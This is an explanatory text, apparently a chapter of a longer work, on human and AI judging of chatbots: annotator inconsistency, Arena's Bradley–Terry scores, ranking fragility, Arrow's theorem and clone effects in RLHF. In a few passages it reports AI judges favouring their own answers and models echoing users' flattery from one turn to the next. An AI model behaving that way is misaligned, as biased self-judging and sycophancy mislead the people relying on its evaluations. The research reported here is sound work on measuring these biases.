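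Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, one participant gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Most of the remaining cases looked like misreadings. They would discard non-attitudes, use constructed preferences cautiously and fix the questions that people misread. The classification depends on the researchers' guesses about why each person changed their mind, and it covers only cases picked for their inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

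Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator rated a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 under one wording and 0 under another. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

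Those reversals show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. They did find inconsistencies among people who had passed attention checks, which answers the objection that the annotators were simply careless.

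A vote between two answers avoids some of this trouble, because there is no scale on which a person's standards can drift, but people can still answer the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came back twice per session and again in later sessions, with the patients' positions shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to repeated comparisons changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, with more changes when each patient had several points in their favour. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, two of their answers to the same question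 will agree 68% of the time, because $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer training a model should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of fatigue. Developers can't tell the two apart from a record of choices alone, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

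Close calls are the least stable in chatbot comparisons too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They often reversed their judgment when they had called one answer slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close comparisons needed to separate two good models.

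An easy way to find such problems is to repeat a few comparisons with the answers' positions swapped. If many people reverse their verdicts, they haven't made up their minds about what they are being asked. If they keep choosing the left-hand answer, the layout is affecting the result.

### What people say they want

An evaluator could ask people what they value and score the models against their answers, instead of collecting votes. This relies on stated preferences, whereas votes are a form of revealed preference. Stated preferences have the advantage of being fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had given two years earlier, 92% agreed the descriptions still reflected what they wanted, although 47% made edits when given the chance.

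People can be wrong about what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which reply they would rather have AI help draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Across 750 comparisons, effort predicted people's choices and urgency didn't, yet participants afterwards ranked urgency first among the four factors. Their memory of their reasons also seems to have shifted, since urgency appeared in 20% of the explanations they gave at the time and 66% of their later reflections.

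Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants were wrong about urgency, but they did recognize that effort mattered, giving it an average rank of 2.18 compared with 2.06 for urgency. The error also made little practical difference. A rule that weighted the factors by people's stated ranks predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from the choices themselves.

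Chen and colleagues found some evidence that what people say they value predicts how they rate answers. They compared the importance that 1,396 PRISM participants had assigned to qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety with the ratings the same people gave to 29,347 answers. Stated priorities had almost no connection with ratings when the researchers measured the qualities by counting features of the text, such as cautionary phrases for safety. A connection appeared when they instead used other participants' views of how strong each model was on a quality. People who said they cared about factuality tended to favour models that others found factual. The effect was small, roughly one point out of 100 for a typical difference in priorities, but it suggests that some apparent failures of self-knowledge come from researchers measuring the wrong thing.

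Answer length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, but the survey had never mentioned it. Participants whose comments asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their other conversations, while participants' priorities among the surveyed qualities didn't predict that weight. An evaluator who wants to know whether people like long answers should therefore ask about length rather than an abstract quality such as helpfulness.

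Votes are the better predictor of future votes, but that doesn't settle which kind of preference to follow. Someone who wants honest criticism of their café plan may still vote for a response that praises it.

### How long an exchange

Most Arena voters decide after one answer. Voting therefore takes little effort, and the comparison is fair because both models have received the same request. In longer conversations, different answers prompt different follow-up questions, and a model may lose only because its questions were harder. HUMAINE avoided this by sending every message to both models, but that made the conversations somewhat less realistic. For example, if one model asks which city the user lives in and the other guesses, the reply "Leeds" fits only the first model's message.

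Kirk and colleagues let each conversation develop freely but also recorded which model people preferred after the first answer. The personally trained version won 32% of those early choices, the version trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22%, and a version that received a written description of the user 18%. The order was the same after at least two minutes of conversation, so an evaluator who only wanted to rank these four models could have stopped after one answer.

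Longer exchanges did reveal behaviour that a single answer can't. Kirk and colleagues used an AI grader to score each turn and found that when users became more flattering and agreeable, the models tended to follow in the next turn, and the same happened in the other direction. Evaluators can check whether a short exchange is enough by asking a sample of people to vote after the first answer and again at the end. If many people change their vote, votes on the first answer are a poor substitute for votes on the whole conversation. Even the longer sessions lasted minutes, so they can't show how people would feel about a model after months of use.

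### When a model stands in for a person

A language model can judge thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few, and it doesn't need recruiting. In July 2026, Arena introduced automated scores called AutoEval to rate new models while human votes accumulated.

Models used as judges can favour their own answers. Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) that language models choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people picked a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for example, a judge with this bias would pick its own in 68%. The comparison with people matters because a model's own answer may in fact be better. An evaluator can check for this bias by using judges from several developers and seeing whether each ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do.

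Kirk and colleagues tested a different kind of substitute, in which a model plays a particular person. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations that the participant had ranked. Its overall scores for the models correlated at 0.99 with the human scores, but this overstates the agreement, since there were only four models and GPT-4o reversed the top two. It identified a participant's favourite 40% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations in the participant's place, this fell to 32%, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

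The simulated users were also biased by the order in which models were listed. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring any one model, but many of the judge's verdicts still depend on position. Simulated users also chose blander topics, such as work–life balance and universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the war in Gaza, so replacing the judges also changed the prompts. Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulation methods exist, so these results show the weaknesses of a common approach rather than the limits of what models can do.

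Models are easier to justify as assistants to human judges than as replacements for them. Petrova and colleagues used one model to warn participants who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and another to sort finished conversations by topic, but neither affected the votes directly. Fradkin and colleagues had a model score the accuracy of every answer, which would have taken people far too long. A second model rescored a sample and agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high in an estimated 81% of cases. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, since both may make the same mistakes, so somebody still has to check a sample of the scores against the facts.

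## Turning votes into scores

Whether people or models do the judging, the result is a list of wins, losses and ties. The simplest way to rank systems is by their share of wins. That is fair if all systems meet the same opponents equally often, as in a football league, but on most leaderboards they don't. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site usually picks public models with equal probability but may show new or leading ones more often. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which language models fight each other in a strategy game, has the same problem. Its models had played 3 to 15 matches each against different mixes of opponents, so their average points aren't directly comparable.

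### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by estimating each system's strength together with the strengths of its opponents. If system A has a score of $a$ and system B a score of $b$, the model predicts

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(a-b)/400}}.$$

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger system a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. The number 400 is a convention from chess that only sets the size of a point.

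Suppose three systems have received these (invented) votes:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 30 | 5 |
| B and C | 320 | 80 |

A beat B and also did better than B against C. B still has the highest share of wins, 72% to A's 67%, but only because most of its votes came from comparisons with C, the weakest system.

The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. Writing $P_{AB}$ for the chance that A beats B, the quantity to maximise is

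$$P_{AB}^{60}\,P_{BA}^{40}\,P_{AC}^{30}\,P_{CA}^{5}\,P_{BC}^{320}\,P_{CB}^{80}.$$

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that this kind of expression has a single maximum and found a simple way to reach it, which *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) sets out. Give each system a positive strength $p$, so that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, and start with every strength at 1. Then replace each strength by the system's number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, in which each opponent contributes the number of votes between the two systems divided by their combined strength. For A, the first round gives

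$$\frac{90}{\frac{100}{1+1}+\frac{35}{1+1}}=1.33.$$

B gets 1.44 and C gets 0.39. These are twice the shares of wins, so B is still ahead. In the second round the opponents' strengths also count, and A rises to 1.60 while B falls to 1.41. After more rounds the strengths settle at a ratio of 6 to 4 to 1. On the leaderboard scale, where a score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, A finishes 70 points above B, and B finishes 241 points above C.

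Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the program enters every win twice, and every tie as one win and one loss. If A gets 40 votes, B gets 30 and another 30 are ties, A has in effect won 55 of 100 and leads by 35 points. Dropping the ties, which Arena has suggested as an alternative, would give A 40 wins out of 70 and a lead of 50 points. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) also treats votes for "both are bad" as ties in its analysis of Arena's data, so a tie between two superb answers affects the scores in the same way as a tie between two useless ones.

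People often call Arena's scores Elo ratings, but Elo updates scores after each vote, so its results depend on the order of the votes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such scores never converge, although they adapt when the competitors change. Fitting all the votes at once converges on the competitors' true strengths if those strengths are fixed. If a company quietly improves its chatbot halfway through the voting, the fitted score will lie between those of the old and new versions. Researchers who compared four ranking methods got different results from the same votes, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

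### Reading a gap

In the week to 6 September 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text board scored from 1,507 down to 1,492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's rankings. With a 15-point gap, the leader should win about 52% of votes against the tenth-placed model, counting ties as half-wins. If 32% of votes are ties or "both bad", as in the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues studied, the leader's answer would win 36 times in 100 and lose 32 times. Most people who used both models for an afternoon would struggle to tell which was ranked higher.

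By late November the gap between first and tenth place on the text board had grown to 26 points, which still means the leader would win only 54% of votes against the tenth model. Gaps can be much larger on other boards. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the board for building web pages with 1,797 points, 109 more than Claude Opus 5 in third place, enough to win about 65% of votes between the two.

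Scores from different boards can't be compared, because each board is fitted separately and has its own arbitrary zero. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against subtracting one board's scores from another's. In the November edition of *AI大模型周榜*, versions of Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,503 for text and 1,824 for web pages, but this doesn't mean that the model is better at web pages than at conversation.

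### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

Small gaps between scores can also be due to chance, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If the statistical model is right and the voting were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. For a system that mostly faces opponents of similar strength, the interval extends roughly $680/\sqrt{n}$ points either side of the score after $n$ votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,262 votes in November should give about ±10, which is what Arena reported. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, it would be about ±22. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. The top two models in early September were two points apart, and each would have needed more than 400,000 votes for their intervals to separate.

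Arena turns these intervals into what it calls a rank spread. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst possible rank is the one the model would have if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and all the others were at the top of theirs. Two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval overlapped those of at least the next two models, so its first place was provisional.

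Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 45 models in a set of Arena votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, 44 points ahead of OpenAI's o3. But o3 could have ranked anywhere from second to seventh, and the model in 18th place could have ranked from 10th to 22nd. They also calculated stricter intervals, because comparing each model with 44 others will produce some differences by chance. The stricter intervals matched Arena's for about half of the models and were wider for the rest.

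A ranking with many ties can still be informative. *SWE-Duel* (2026) ranked 11 coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software) and couldn't distinguish any two adjacent agents with 95% confidence. But the top agent's rank lay between 1 and 5 and the bottom agent's between 9 and 11, so there is little doubt that the top agent was better than the bottom one.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which votes happened to be collected. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that its intervals don't account for how results might change with newly generated answers, different judges or a redesigned tournament. Such intervals also treat votes as independent. If one person casts 500 votes and always prefers bullet points, those votes contain less information than 500 votes from different people, and the published interval will be too narrow. An evaluator who knows which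 votes came from the same person can check for this by resampling voters, keeping each person's votes together, instead of resampling individual votes, and seeing whether the intervals widen.

### The study of removed votes

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested whether removing a handful of votes could change which model ranks first. They looked for the smallest set of votes that would do this. Checking every set is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, starting with the most closely matched models. It removes the votes that contribute most, then refits the scores to check that the order has changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method may miss smaller sets.

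| Data | Judge | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
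| MT-bench (fixed questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench (fixed questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One voter had asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. The other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and chose a small model called StripedHyena. Without these two defeats, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two originally ranked higher, but removing a model's defeats can only help it.) In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

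Upsets like these have a large effect because a vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If the scores give GPT-4 a 95% chance of winning, a defeat moves its score 19 times as far as a victory. Even so, for a model with 5,000 votes, removing two such defeats raises the score by less than half a point. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been nearly tied, so a small change could reverse their order. Huang and colleagues confirmed that closeness matters. Changing the leader took 38 removals after they deleted every vote involving the runner-up, and 63 after they deleted the models in second to fifth place.

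The percentage also makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because it is a share of all votes, and most votes involve neither of the two models that changed places. Every vote that Huang and colleagues had to remove from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of them. By the same arithmetic as above, deleting about 90 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins over equally strong rivals would erase the seven-point lead it held in November. Those wins make up 2% of the model's own votes, but only 0.001% of the 9.2 million on the board.

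Removing data at random affects rankings far less than removing carefully chosen data. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader never changed.

Confidence intervals don't remove the problem entirely. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes was enough to change which models were tied for first place, even after accounting for the intervals. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake the higher-ranked one by enough that their intervals don't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but several datasets still failed the test when changes were limited to 5% of the votes.

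Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and wider gaps between them would have the same effect.

The study undermines the claim that companies tend to advertise, that the model in first place is better than the one in second. It doesn't undermine the broad order, since a handful of votes couldn't put Vicuna-13B above GPT-4. It also doesn't show that the voters judged badly, because the NBA ranking was nearly as easy to overturn and basketball results don't depend on taste.

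### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single score that is assumed to apply against every opponent. Suppose that in the example above A had won only 20 of its 35 votes against C, with the other results unchanged. No set of three scores would then fit all the results. The best-fitting scores put A 15 points ahead of B. They predict that A would win 52 of its 100 votes against B and 28 of its 35 against C, but it actually won 60 and 20. Chance alone would produce a mismatch this large less than one time in a thousand. An evaluator can check for this failure by comparing predicted and actual results for every pair.

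When the assumption fails, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. If A had faced C ten times as often in this second example and won the same share, it would have dropped from 15 points ahead of B to nearly 90 behind, even though it beat B 60 to 40. Arena reweights its votes so that its choice of pairings doesn't bias the scores, but someone still has to decide how much each opponent should count. If every pair counts equally, the order is the same as under the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins.

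The model also assumes that a system is equally strong for every voter. If half of the voters choose A 75% of the time and the other half choose B 75% of the time, A and B get the same score, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator can fit separate scores for different groups, as Petrova and colleagues did for age, and check whether the differences exceed the uncertainty in the scores. If nobody knows which groups matter, repeated votes from the same people help, because a person with a real preference will tend to keep choosing the same system.

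A model's strength can also vary with the task, as Arena's own boards show. In early September, Claude Fable 5 was 14 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the text board but 32 points behind the same version of Opus 5 on the web page board. The intervals didn't overlap on either board, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. LMArena has extended its software to account for features of the answers, which it uses to adjust for style, but a single overall score still averages across tasks. More votes make that average more precise but don't make the tasks more alike, as Neuhof and Benjamini point out. Someone who wants a model to build web pages would do better to use the web page ranking, even if it is noisier than the overall one.

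## Combining people who disagree

A Bradley–Terry fit turns votes into a ranking even when the voters want incompatible things. Suppose three friends ask a chatbot to plan a week in Lisbon, and it offers one plan built around museums, one around beaches and one around food. They rank the plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Museums | Beaches | Food |
| Ben | Beaches | Food | Museums |
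| Chloe | Food | Museums | Beaches |

Ana and Chloe prefer museums to beaches, Ana and Ben prefer beaches to food, and Ben and Chloe prefer food to museums. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. Whichever plan the group picks, two of the three prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and voting theorists call it a Condorcet cycle.

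No three scores can reproduce these majorities, since museums would have to score above beaches, beaches above food, and food above museums. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three plans the same score, so it predicts an even split in every comparison, although each one was two to one.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some other method could always find a sensible group ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, if there are at least three options and "sensible" means meeting five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them these names:

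- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Ana's opinion of the food plan, for example, can't affect whether museums finish above beaches.

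The proof shows that any method meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking follows them whenever they agree. The three friends together are decisive by weak Pareto. The main step is to show that every decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set.

Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive as a pair, and the three people have the rankings in the table. Ana and Ben both prefer beaches to food, so the group ranking puts beaches above food. If it also puts beaches above museums, Ben has prevailed against both of the others. If it doesn't, museums are at least level with beaches and therefore above food. Ana has then prevailed against Ben and Chloe, who both prefer food to museums.

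Suppose Ben is the one who prevails, so that beaches finish above museums even though Ana and Chloe prefer museums. By independence, he prevails on that pair whatever anyone thinks of food. Now suppose Ben ranks beaches first, museums second and food third, while Ana and Chloe both rank museums first. Beaches finish above museums because Ben prevails, and museums finish above food because everyone agrees. Beaches must then finish above food, however Ana and Chloe rank those two. Ben therefore decides that pair as well, and repeating the argument shows that he decides every other pair. With more voters, the argument applies to sets of people instead of individual friends, and the decisive set shrinks until it contains one person.

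### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's impossibility result depends on assumptions that don't always hold, and dropping either of two of them can avoid the impossibility. The result therefore may not justify some political theorists' conclusion that the will of the people is an illusion.

Arrow allowed people to submit only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using grades instead can avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If each friend grades every plan from "poor" to "excellent" and the group ranks plans by their middle grade, the order of museums and beaches doesn't depend on anyone's grade for food, and no cycle can arise. But "good" has to mean roughly the same thing to Ana as to Ben, and Arena's founders doubted that different people would mean the same thing by marks out of ten.

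Arrow also allowed people to disagree in any way. Suppose instead that the friends disagree only about how long the plan should be. Each has a favourite length and likes a plan less the further it is from that length in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting on them doesn't produce cycles. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite length wins.

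Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking that no arrangement makes Condorcet's rankings single-peaked. Any arrangement of the three Lisbon plans in a line puts one in the middle, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last. But each plan is somebody's last choice. Preferences about an answer's length or formality may well be single-peaked. When answers differ in length, tone and politics at once, cycles can occur again.

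According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because a similar theorem covers that case. Arrow's theorem shows that a method that handles every possible set of rankings has to give up at least one condition, not that cycles are common. A Bradley–Terry fit gives up independence.

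### The voting rule behind the scores

When every pair counts equally, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average share of wins, as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where every answer can have any score.

Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and let $r(y)$ be the score of $y$. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model predicts that $y$ beats $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that maximise

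$$\sum_{y\neq z}P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

In other words, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie adds one half to both sides and makes the left side $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every answer. Since $f$ is increasing, an answer with more wins has a higher score.

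Zermelo published the key equation in 1929. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF, where the people comparing responses may have different values. Developers who use RLHF are therefore using a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the same point about preference training in general.

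The rule can give odd results. Suppose that 51 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B and the other 49 prefer B, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The 51 rank A over B over B′, and the 49 rank B over B′ over A.

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| B′ | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

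B now leads, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A Bradley–Terry fit to these votes puts B about 123 points ahead of A on Arena's scale. It predicts that B would win 67% of comparisons with A, but B actually wins 49%.

A small change in how developers prepare the data reverses the result again. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks options by the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each option beats by majority. A beats two opponents and B beats one, so A wins.

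### Near-copies

Voting theorists call options like B′ "clones". A company could exploit clones on a leaderboard by entering many variants of its model. In training, they arise unintentionally because developers usually sample the answers for comparison from a language model, which often produces the same answer in different words.

B gained because everyone preferred it to its copy. Copies can also change the order when people can't tell them apart. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 65% prefer Y to Z, and people split evenly between X and Z. Averaged over its comparisons, X is preferred 55% of the time and Y 52.5%, so X leads. If someone adds an indistinguishable copy of Z, X falls to 53.3% and Y rises to 56.7%. The copy makes comparisons with Z count twice, and Y does better against Z than X does.

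Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what avoiding this requires. If a new answer is close enough to an existing one, adding it should barely change the existing scores, and the two answers should get nearly the same score. They prove that the standard fit fails this test and propose a fix based on weights.

The method places every answer in a space of possible answers, with similar answers close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square that has answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a new answer close to one of the answers with weight 0.375. The new answer gets 0.395 and the old one drops to 0.025, so the two together weigh only slightly more than the old one did alone. The other two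 answers keep most of their weight, dropping from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the example with X, Y and Z, the two copies of Z would share Z's original weight, and X would lead again.

However, the repair doesn't put A back ahead of B. If A gets half the weight and B and B′ get a quarter each, with each answer's comparison with itself counted as a tie, B still has the higher weighted share of wins, 0.62 to A's 0.505. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people choose almost at random between nearly identical answers. If everyone notices the small flaw in B′, that assumption fails, and B keeps its easy wins over B′. To put A ahead, an evaluator would have to leave out the comparisons between B and B′ or treat the two as one option.

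To test the repair, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They also used the model to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest scores to answers about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, answers about art scored highest. With the weights, adding the copies left the average scores for the three topics roughly unchanged. The researchers designed the test to bring out the problem, so it doesn't show how often copies distort real training data.

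Someone also has to decide which answers count as close. Procaccia and colleagues measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. Two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug might be very close by this measure, but treating them as copies would be a mistake.

### Overruling everyone

When every answer can have any score, the fit at least ranks one answer above another if everyone prefers it. If everyone prefers B to B′, anyone who prefers B′ to a third answer also prefers B to it, so B's average share must be higher than that of B′.

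Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently. They must score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text, and adjusting the formula for one answer changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They proved that the best-fitting model can put one answer above another even though every voter prefers the second. This holds for Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other ways to measure fit.

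In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample behind the proof. In this version, which uses invented names and numbers, answers have two features, detail and warmth. For 60% of people, an answer's value is the sum of its detail and warmth. The other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
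|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| Bare | 1 | 1 |

The larger group prefers the thorough answer to the moderate one and the moderate one to the bare one. The smaller group ranks them in the opposite order. People split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The amounts of detail are evenly spaced too, so the fitted model gives detail a positive weight and warmth zero weight.

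Adding an almost identical twin of each answer hardly changes the fit. The bare answer's twin has 0.99 units of detail and 1.02 of warmth. Both groups prefer this twin to the original, the larger group because its total is higher and the smaller group because it has less detail. But the model scores the twin lower, because in its formula the lost detail outweighs the added warmth. The unanimous vote for the twin has little influence on the fit because the two answers differ so slightly.

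A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks, and they conjecture that it extends to larger networks. They also show that better data can help, because a weighted-sum model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all combinations of feature differences evenly and all differences are equally large. Real data won't meet these conditions, but developers could get closer by reweighting comparisons or collecting missing ones. Even with ideal data, the model may overrule a majority.

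With real data, the failure seems to be uncommon. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used rankings from a study of group deliberation, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each question. A weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model fitted to the rankings for 500 questions reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. A method they designed to avoid reversals reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. They appear to have counted reversals in the same rankings they used for fitting, so the improvement doesn't show that their method would better predict people's views of new statements. With five voters, a majority can be as small as three to two, and reversing one is much less serious than overruling everyone.

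Unanimity is rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a company judges answers by a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. One answer could then be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

### Lotteries and other rules

A group with cyclic preferences could also choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option would beat the lottery on average. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. The probabilities $p$ form a maximal lottery if

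$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option } z.$$

For the trip to Lisbon, the lottery gives each plan a probability of one third. Against the beach plan, for example, the museum plan wins by one vote, the food plan loses by one and the beach plan ties with itself, so the lottery's average margin is zero. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. It would therefore choose A over B in the earlier example, whether or not B′ was on the list.

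Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training, as Halpern and colleagues describe. Developers use a model that looks at two answers and predicts which one people will prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for the version $\pi$ of the chatbot that does best against its toughest rival $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Developers approximate the solution by training the chatbot against versions of itself, usually with the same kind of drift penalty as in RLHF. In theory, the method also has lower distortion than a Borda-based fit, so it loses less welfare in the worst case.

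The most obvious drawback of a lottery is that people who ask the same question may get different answers. This is harmless for holiday plans, but if voters' mistakes about a drug interaction produced a cycle, the lottery would sometimes pick a dangerous answer. A lottery also doesn't give leaderboard readers the full ranking they want.
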